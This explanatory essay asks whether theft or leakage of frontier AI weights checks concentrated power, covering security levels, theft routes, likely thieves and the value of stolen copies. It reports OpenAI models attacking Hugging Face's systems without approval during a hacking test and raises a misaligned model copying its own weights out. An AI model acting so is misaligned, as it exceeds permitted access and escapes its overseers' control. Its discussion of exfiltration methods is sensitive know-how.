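# Theft and leakage of frontier AI weights as a check on concentrated power

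## The argument and its terms

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability reached so far, whether or not they have been released. The companies that build them mostly keep the weights secret, but this is hard to do. Some writers on AI policy think the world benefits from this difficulty, because no company or government can hold a monopoly on powerful AI for long if others can steal it. Others think theft gives powerful AI to hostile states, criminals and careless developers, and makes races between rivals more dangerous. The question is whether the world is safer from an AI monopoly if nobody can keep frontier weights secret.

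### Weights and copies

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that turns input text into output text. The weights are the numbers used in those operations. They start out random, so the output is noise. Training passes huge amounts of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts each number slightly to improve the output. The finished model's abilities are stored in those numbers. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights, treats them as the product of all the costly inputs to a model: chips, data and research into training methods. A rival who copies the weights file gets the model without needing those inputs to train it.

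The gap in cost is very wide. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but these figures leave out most of the cost of development. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Spending has risen since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that figure covers more than training.

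A frontier model's weights are small enough to carry. Those of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). One consumer hard drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in about three and a half hours. According to RAND, whoever has the file still needs the model's architecture and inference compute. The architecture is the arrangement of operations into which the weights fit, and an expert may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. Inference compute is the chips and energy needed to run a trained model. RAND put its cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, says a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at negligible marginal cost.

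The developer also cannot recall a copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, limit or revoke access, update its protections and switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy, which its holder can retrain, combine with other models or pass on without the developer's knowledge. Hosting sites can take down a public file. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that this stops many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

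### Four ways a capability spreads

Theft means taking weights without permission, by intrusion or through an insider. The thief usually keeps the copy private. A leak is an unauthorised release after which anyone can download the weights, as happened to a Meta language model in March 2023. A theft becomes a leak if the thief publishes the weights.

In an open release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights of a model, which is then called an open-weight model. One example is Kimi K3, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described as approaching the performance of leading American models. Its arrival set off a public dispute in July 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, defended open release as a source of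 competition. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so that the new model gains some of the original's ability without anyone copying its weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote during the same dispute that distillation cannot give China's developers models equal or superior to American ones, but can bring them within a few months of the American frontier.

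Distillation, which developers often object to, produces only an imitation of the model. Open release provides the model itself, but by the developer's choice. Theft and leakage are the only routes by which the model itself gets out against the developer's will, so only they test the idea that weak security protects the world. Distillation and open release are useful comparisons because they may spread much of the same ability even without theft or leakage.

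### Three kinds of concentration

Power is concentrated when a few people, one company or one government can impose their will and little can stop them. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs build on Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance. They call concentration "extreme" only when three conditions hold: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so self-reinforcing that nobody can contest or undo it. The third condition is entrenchment. A monopoly that loses its customers after two years had concentrated power but was not entrenched.

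"AI monopoly" can mean any of three things.

- **A company over its market.** A firm controls a model that governments and industries cannot do without, and uses this to dictate terms and resist regulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a company could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping the rules while its influence lasts.
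- **A government or faction over its own people.** Dictators have always needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and put down uprisings. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the need would vanish if AI systems loyal to the ruler did that work. The faction may also start inside an AI company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes executives or officials who demand sole access to the newest systems on grounds of security or productivity, and then use them to seize power.
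- **One state over others.** A country's AI gives it military and intelligence capabilities that cancel its rivals' deterrents, or its economy simply outgrows everyone else's. Amodei's chief fear belongs here: an authoritarian government that builds better models than the United States and gains permanent military superiority.

These forms of concentrated power can overlap, as when a government takes over the company that leads the market. They still need separate treatment because a single theft could weaken one and strengthen another. If a foreign intelligence service copies an American company's best model, the company loses exclusive control of it and the United States loses some of its advantage, but the service's own government gains a tool for watching its citizens.

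### The protective argument

In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan questions what he sees as a consensus that better security at AI companies is good. He imagines a world where nobody can steal a trained model. Whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could then "essentially dominate everyone else". The premises of the case for insecurity are as follows.

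1. Power rests on exclusive possession of the best model. Stead and Hobbs count uneven access to advanced models among the main ways in which AI could empower a few. The gap might open gradually, as one company or country extends its advantage, or suddenly, if AI systems begin to improve themselves in one place. Uneven access to chips is a separate item on their list.
2. Weights will get out. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, describes people who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that the effort would slow research too much to be worth it. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. Brundage himself disagrees with them. RAND's scale of security levels, from SL1 for amateur attackers to SL5 for the most capable states, gives the disagreement a measure.
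3. Those who obtain the weights can use them. They can find the inference compute and the skill to run the model at a scale that matters.
4. Several holders restrain one another. Companies undercut each other's prices, and states deter each other. Rivals also have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, a point that Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes in favour of several legitimate projects over one. The protective argument extends it to thieves.
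5. This restraint outweighs the harm that the new holders do. Jordan leaves misuse out of his post, and says that for anyone mainly worried about misuse the case for better security is much stronger.

It follows that weak security is a safeguard against monopoly, and that a company or state that made its weights impossible to steal would remove that safeguard. The argument needs all five premises. For instance, if those who obtain stolen or leaked weights lack the chips to run them, they can't restrain the original holder.

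The claim that weights will get out can also mean two things. The stronger version is that thieves will succeed whatever companies spend on security, which leaves nothing to decide. In the weaker version, each security improvement shuts out some thieves, delays others or raises their costs. Only this version bears on policy, because one can then ask whether a given improvement is worth having.

### The contrary argument

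Most writing on AI security starts from the opposite view, that the theft of weights is a danger. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a finished model is just a large file, and that an adversary who steals it immediately matches trillions of dollars of investment. He thought the theft of GPT-4 would matter little, but he worried about the theft of a model that could automate AI research. This view rests on three premises.

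1. The new holders are the best thieves and not the public. Theft rewards skill at intrusion, which intelligence services have in abundance; Aschenbrenner names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Such a thief has little reason to share. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling public access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price.
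2. They lack safeguards, the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit harmful use of a model. Filters, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers and do not travel with the file. Refusal training sits in the weights, and further training can undo it. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves do not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely.
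3. A shrinking lead leaves less time for safety. The leader is the company or state with the most capable model at a given time, and its lead is the time a rival would need to match that model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a theft could erase years of advantage and worsen race dynamics. In Aschenbrenner's account a lead of one to two years gives a reasonable margin to make very powerful systems safe, and a lead of one to two months gives none.

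On this view, theft spreads power to holders who are less accountable than the developer and puts everyone under more pressure to hurry. Some of its supporters also reject the idea of mutual restraint. According to *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, if AI yields weapons that favour the attacker, only a threat of mutual destruction can deter their use, and such threats break down as the number of holders grows.

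A person can accept both arguments in part. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could rupture the balance of power between states and that its spread will make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. Someone who shares both concerns needs to know how large the two risks are relative to each other, and when a theft reduces one by more than it increases the other.

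### The counterfactual test

Both the protective argument and the contrary one need a counterfactual test, which compares the world in which a particular theft happens with the same world without it. It isn't enough to show that a theft did harm or that a monopoly never came about. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this test for open releases, called "marginal risk", which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For theft, the comparison must also count benefits, including any weakening of a monopoly.

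Suppose a rival would need nine months to match the leader's present model by training its own. Stealing the weights today saves it nine months. If the rival could have distilled a near-equal model in three months, the theft saves only three. The same reasoning applies to harm, since a criminal gains little from a leaked model that is no better than one already free to download. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. Theft may save outsiders far more time when a developer uses a model only in-house, because they never see its outputs and so cannot distil it.

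The expectation of theft also changes behaviour before any theft takes place. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that a state gains less by reaching AGI first, and loses less by coming second, if the winner's weights are easy to steal. Judging a policy therefore requires comparing a world where everyone expects theft to succeed with one where everyone expects it to fail. The answer can differ from the one for a single theft, which may do harm even if the general expectation of theft has made the world calmer. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, may together add a great deal. A series of thefts could do the same.

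## Who could obtain the weights, and how likely it is

The argument that theft and leakage check concentrated power holds only if weights get out. How likely that is depends on who wants them and how well the developer guards them. A security team that can keep out a criminal gang may have little chance against a large intelligence service. The thief's identity also matters to the argument because someone who posts a model online spreads its power much further than someone who keeps it private.

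### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each security level is the protection a system needs against one class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
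| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine work | Intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

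RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 will "likely" stop its attackers. Its wording for SL5, the highest level, is more cautious and requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most of them.

The two lowest levels consist of what any well-run technology company does, such as prompt software updates, strong passwords and guarded data centres. At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, possibly as an employee. Staff therefore work with the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and two independent layers of defence protect the weights. SL4 requires four layers, and hardware that caps how fast data can leave the storage system. SL5 requires eight layers, and the weights must be cut off from all outside networks except where the model is serving customers.

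RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and concluded that strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another. Eight of them are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority.

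RAND's estimates also concern a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the odds that one works. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a company that notices one will tighten its defences. Banerjee suggests that a thief might therefore get only one chance, although he would not be surprised if there were many.

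### What developers claim

According to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which is the aim of SL3, while others have made no public commitment on security. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI.

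The leading companies have announced further measures since then, partly because their own models have become good at hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, lists stricter isolation of its internal systems, encryption of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and monitoring of everything the models do inside the company.

OpenAI strengthened its security after an accident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an automated attack on its infrastructure. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The models were taking a hacking test at the time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to harden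 its infrastructure, and delayed certain larger training runs for longer.

In November, Anthropic announced a longer delay. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei adds that no security incident prompted the decision, and that the next generation required a higher standard "than we had at that time". One of the leading developers thus judged its own security too weak for the model it was about to train.

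These announcements describe measures and intentions, but none claims a RAND level, and an outsider would struggle to check such a claim. *AI Security Priorities* puts methods for auditing AI companies' security among the ten most important things the field still has to develop. The same list includes confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the chip while the chip works on it, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights. RAND had counted confidential computing among the requirements for SL4 and recommended developing a device much like the module for SL5. If the field still has to build or deploy both, SL5 is probably still out of reach, and few developers can be far into SL4.

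### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, although intruders had got into other systems at leading companies, including Microsoft's email. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in 2026 either.

Taken literally, the finding does not account for NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. Intruders broke into its systems in October 2022, and its image models soon appeared online for anyone to download. But Bengio and colleagues were discussing closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and NovelAI had adapted its image model from an open one at far lower cost. Although the breach proves that thieves do take weights, it is poor evidence of how well the largest developers protect theirs.

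RAND also counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The two models are Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral that became known as Miqu. In both cases the weights seem to have got out through someone who had the developer's permission to hold a copy, so nobody had to break in.

The lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is probably not very reassuring. According to RAND, most state-backed intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks that they knew of had never become public. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected a state had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from an AI company.

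US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A firm with those models' weights could have produced the outputs on its own chips, so these six probably did not have the weights. An intelligence service might still hold a copy that it does not share with its country's companies.

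On 23 July 2026, a team from the security firm Hacktron AI was testing OpenAI's security when it found a flaw connected to Discourse, forum software from an outside supplier. With the help of Anthropic's Claude, the team reached an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and from there the company's private code repositories. The team told OpenAI about its findings. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had fixed the flaws and paid the team $6,500.

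The reported access was to code, not weights, but states have used a similar route. According to Ladish, Chinese hackers obtained designs for the American F-35 fighter by first breaking into the less secure companies among its many contractors. An AI developer also depends on many suppliers, and each may offer a way in.

### Attacks are getting cheaper

As Claude's part in the Hacktron test indicates, AI models now do much of the work that used to require a skilled team, and the price is falling. RAND's 2024 scale could not take this change into account. The best measurement of it comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which people or models can practise attacks. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete an earlier range, which represented a small,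 weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

The institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched less than three months later, cut that to 15.4 hours and $168.

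The models had three advantages that a real thief might lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A developer's weights should also be behind more barriers than an ordinary company network has. Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, found clearer limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges Irregular rates as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the top class, "Elite".

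Cheaper attacks help some thieves more than others. A state that badly wants a model already has the people to try to steal it. RAND cites testimony by a director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and saving a few hundred dollars hardly matters to a force that size. It could matter a great deal to a criminal group that can get a capable model without safeguards. Developers can also run the same models on their own systems and fix the flaws before anyone else finds them. The Zero Energy result is therefore good evidence that the cost of breaking into a fairly well-built network has fallen sharply, but much weaker evidence that frontier weights have become easier to steal.

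### Brundage's reply to the pessimists

Some people conclude from such facts that nobody can keep a determined state out. US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches, and an AI company is unlikely to do better than an intelligence agency. Brundage agrees with much of this, and writes that the measures companies think they can afford on their own will not stop the most capable states. But he replies that a company does not have to protect everything equally well, and that weights are unusually easy to guard for something so valuable.

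The size of the weights makes them easier to protect. Nobody can memorise a file of a terabyte or more, so it has to leave a data centre through a cable or on a physical device, and engineers can limit how much data a cable carries. It also helps that very few people need the file. Customers and most of the developer's own researchers only send the model inputs and receive outputs. A company could therefore keep the weights in a tightly secured system, pass queries and answers through a connection with limited bandwidth, and require several people to approve any transfer of the file. Brundage compares this with protecting the private keys that secure internet traffic. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and billions of people rely on them, but the organisations that hold them routinely keep them safe.

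Ideas are much harder to keep secret than weights. A researcher can remember a new training method and explain it in a sentence or two, and researchers often move between companies. Brundage suspects that protecting most such secrets would cost too much. RAND makes the same point about a model's architecture, which is far smaller than the weights and must be known by many more employees. The Hacktron test fits this distinction, since an ordinary employee's account was enough to reach the code.

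Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's network would give the security team more time to notice a theft. If a developer cut a one-gigabit-per-second connection to a thousandth of its capacity, copying a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take about 144 days instead of three and a half hours. But a popular model has to send out a lot of data in normal use. If a billion users each receive one kilobyte of text a day, the service sends out a terabyte daily, and a thief who could disguise weights as answers could hide a lot of data in that traffic. This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

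A model that the developer uses only in-house is easier to secure, because far less data needs to leave the building. This is a problem for the argument that theft and leakage protect against concentrated power, since a company or faction that wanted to gain power through AI might well keep its best model to itself.

Brundage wants to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equivalent one. But as models become more expensive to build, a state can justify spending more on a theft. The Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Companies also had yet to build the protection Brundage described. The confidential computing available when he wrote could not handle full-size models, and *AI Security Priorities* still treats this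 as work to be done. He gives good reasons to think that strong protection for weights is possible, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that no developer has it yet.

### Who would receive the weights

If weights get out, the effect on power depends on who gets them and whether the recipient shares them. The table compares five possible recipients. The last one, the public, receives a model when someone else leaks it, not by stealing it.

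| Recipient | Ability to steal | Main motive | Does the copy stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Highest | Faster AI research; military use and surveillance | Almost certainly |
| Competing company | Moderate alone, high with a state's help | Catching up with the leader | Very probably |
| Criminal group | Moderate, and rising as AI improves | Ransom, sale or misuse | Uncertain |
| Ideological insider | High, if the job gives access | Belief that the model should belong to everyone | No |
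| The public, through a leak | None needed | Any | No |

Several of the reasons Banerjee lists for stealing weights are weak. A thief could not profit from selling access, and would learn little about how to build the next model because weights reveal little besides the architecture. Selling the weights to another state might bring in $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts that the price would hold while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the best closed ones.

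The strongest motives on Banerjee's list belong to states. A state might steal a model to remove its safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development, or to get a model that its developer has not released. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times faster and that OpenAI uses only internally. A country that stole it could speed up its own research just as much and might overtake the leader. If the country already had enough chips and researchers, the faster research would be worth far more than any sale of the weights.

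A state that stole a model would also have good reasons to keep it secret. Publishing the model would reveal the theft, seriously damage the state's diplomatic relations, and give its other rivals the same advantage. Even offering the model as a service would be risky. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then test any suspicious service by entering that phrase.

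That kind of test would be even more dangerous for a competing company, which could face legal action and lose customers. Instead of stealing the weights, a company can also hire away researchers who know the ideas, or distil the model through its public interface. Theft makes most sense for a company protected by its government, and the effect is then much the same as theft by that state.

Criminal groups have broken into large technology companies. Ladish describes Lapsus$, a loose group that stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft in 2022, along with the usernames and passwords of 71,000 Nvidia employees. It got in by deceiving people and needed no advanced tools. If such a group stole model weights, it would probably demand a ransom or look for a buyer. If nobody paid, it might publish them, so criminals are one of the likelier sources of a public leak.

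An insider who believes that AI should belong to everyone could also steal the weights in order to publish them, and may need no hacking skill to do so. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders pose a significant risk, and its SL2 measures are not designed to stop them. Banerjee also mentions ideological release, but by outside activists, and considers it very unlikely that they could break into a leading developer unless AI came to favour attackers heavily.

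His list also includes the model itself. A misaligned model might copy its own weights to computers that nobody monitors. No human rival would gain from this, so the theft would do nothing to balance power between people. The Hugging Face incident shows that models can break into outside systems without their developer's approval. When OpenAI later recreated the conditions of the incident with decoy targets and the safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

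### What imperfect security lets through

Better security reduces some kinds of theft more than others. If all the leading developers reached SL3, criminal groups and disgruntled employees, who are the thieves most likely to publish what they took, would mostly fail. Reaching SL4 would also defeat most routine state operations. The remaining thefts would be the few that the most capable states treat as a top priority, and those states would keep their copies secret. The current trend in security therefore reduces the chance of a public leak much more than the chance of a transfer from one great power to another.

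The argument that theft protects against concentrated power needs several holders who restrain one another. Strong but imperfect security would leave perhaps two or three holders, which weakens the argument. There is also little reason to expect them to be responsible. Ladish argues that theft selects for less careful organisations, since one under enough pressure to steal a model will probably not apply the original developer's safety plans.

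Two developments could change this order. If AI makes hacking easy enough, less capable attackers may get past defences that would have stopped them in 2024, at least until developers strengthen those defences. States may also fail to keep stolen weights secret. The US National Security Agency and the CIA have both had hacking tools leak, and an agency that holds a foreign model has to protect it from other thieves. A secret copy could become public years later, although by then the model may no longer be near the frontier.

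Most of these lists omit the developer's own government. RAND assumes the attacker is a foreign state and warns that protecting the weights becomes much harder when a state's security services target organisations in their own country. Such a government might not need hackers, because it can send officers into the building or pressure staff. If it acquired the weights, the company would lose exclusive control of the model, but the power would pass to an institution that already commands the police and the army.

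## What a stolen copy is worth

A thief who obtains the weights has the leader's model, but not the leader's chips, staff or next model. The argument that theft checks concentrated power assumes that the copy would still let its new holder restrain the leader. That depends on how many copies the holder can run, how soon they fall behind, whether the holder can build a successor and whether the holder can trust a model that someone else trained. An ordinary model loses most of its value within months, but an unreleased model that speeds up AI research could be worth much more.

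### Chips to run it on

Two holders of the same weights have equally capable models, but they may have very different amounts of AI labour. A thief with a tenth of the leader's inference compute can run a tenth as many copies at the same speed. If the leader runs a million AI programmers, the thief can run 100,000.

For some purposes, running a few copies is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the Zero Energy network cost $168, so someone who stole a similar model to break into networks would not need a large data centre. Running much of an economy on AI or reading a whole population's messages would take far more chips. Even a single copy of a large model needs substantial hardware, since Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H100 chips.

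Running a model has also become a larger part of the cost of using it. Recent models reason at length before they answer, and usually do better the longer they reason. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that this lowers the value of stolen weights. Developers used to improve their models mainly by training them on more chips, and a thief got that improvement free with the weights. But anyone who runs a model, including a thief, has to pay for longer reasoning on every task.

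Ord imagines that training compute stays at GPT-4's level while the inference compute spent on each task grows a hundredfold. The same chips could then handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A thief would save the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, but would spend far more than that to run it as widely as people use today's leading models. Ord adds that the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more to run than those workers earn. A thief would find such a system valuable to study, but could not use it as cheap labor.

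A thief with few chips can also run more copies by letting each one think for less time. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could therefore run as many copies as the leader, but each would perform like a model trained with about a fifth of the compute. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, because extra reasoning helps much more with some tasks than with others. It helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so a thief might do best to use its chips on a few hard problems of that kind.

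Ord's conclusion depends on what the developer uses the extra inference for. A developer can also have a slow, expensive version of a model produce examples, then train the next model to give similar answers quickly. This puts the benefit back in the weights, where a thief can take it. Developers spend heavily on both. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Inference costs therefore limit what a thief can do with a copy, but they don't make the weights worthless.

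### How many chips a rival state has

Most writers have China in mind as the rival, and US export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, and so how much power the buildings could use. They then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early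 2028.

The 7% figure compares two sites, not two countries. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. A state with stolen weights also would not need one enormous site because, as Ord points out, inference is much easier to spread over many locations than training is.

National shares are a better guide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are less powerful models, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

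A narrower count of ownership, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), gives Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Running stolen weights on rented chips would be risky because the chips' owner might notice, but smuggled chips would work very well. Epoch AI put the smuggled total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 3% of the world's stock, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate brings China's share to about 8%.

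Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the ratio could reach about 100 to 1 by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

China's ability to match the leader also depends on whether the leader is a company or a country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so China's share of 8% to 10% would be 1.4 to 1.7 million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them to serve around a billion people. If the Chinese government had taken over every AI chip in the country at that time, it could have run a stolen OpenAI model on at least the same scale as OpenAI, but the chips could have done little else.

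A theft could erase an American lead in model quality overnight, but China still could not match the United States as a whole in compute. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so the American government could call on far more chips than its leading AI company uses. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. Even if the two countries had equally good models, Parrack writes, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

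### How quickly a copy ages

A stolen copy goes out of date as the leader trains new models. Suppose a rival's own models normally trail the leader's by L months, and the rival steals the leader's best model. After t months, the copy is t months out of date. Once t is greater than L, the rival's own models are better than the copy, and the rival has no more use for it. The rival's lag after t months is therefore min(t, L).

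If the rival steals a new model every T months, its average lag works out as follows.

- **When T is at most L**, the lag rises steadily from zero to T and then drops back to zero with the next theft. The average is T/2.
- **When T is greater than L**, the lag rises from zero to L over the first L months and stays at L for the remaining T − L months. The average is L − L²/(2T).

Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the leading American companies are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. The table shows the average lag at both ends of that range.

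| Time between thefts | Average lag if L is 6 months | Average lag if L is 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 24 months | 5.3 months | 7.3 months |
| No thefts | 6 months | 9 months |

One theft a year shortens a rival's six-month lag by only a month and a half, while four a year shorten it by four and a half months. To stay near the frontier by stealing, the rival has to steal repeatedly, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. An intruder who remained inside the developer's network for years might manage this, but a criminal group that got in once would not.

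Stealing a given model also saves less money as time passes. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year, as chips and training methods improve. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $25 million to match in a year and about $6 million in two.

Suppose now that the two sides no longer move at the same steady pace, because the leader automates much of its research and progresses ten times as fast while the rival carries on as before. Measured at the old pace, a month-old copy would be ten months behind the leader, and a rival that stole a new model every three months would be fifteen months behind on average. If the rival had started six months behind and stole only one model, its own models would catch up with the copy after half a year, but by then both would be sixty months behind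 the leader by the same measure.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It omits the time a thief needs to get a model running, and it assumes smooth progress when progress may come in jumps. It also measures time rather than power, and a model far behind the leader's may still be good enough to defend a country's networks or watch its citizens. Most importantly, it omits the possibility that a rival might use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

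### Know-how the weights do not include

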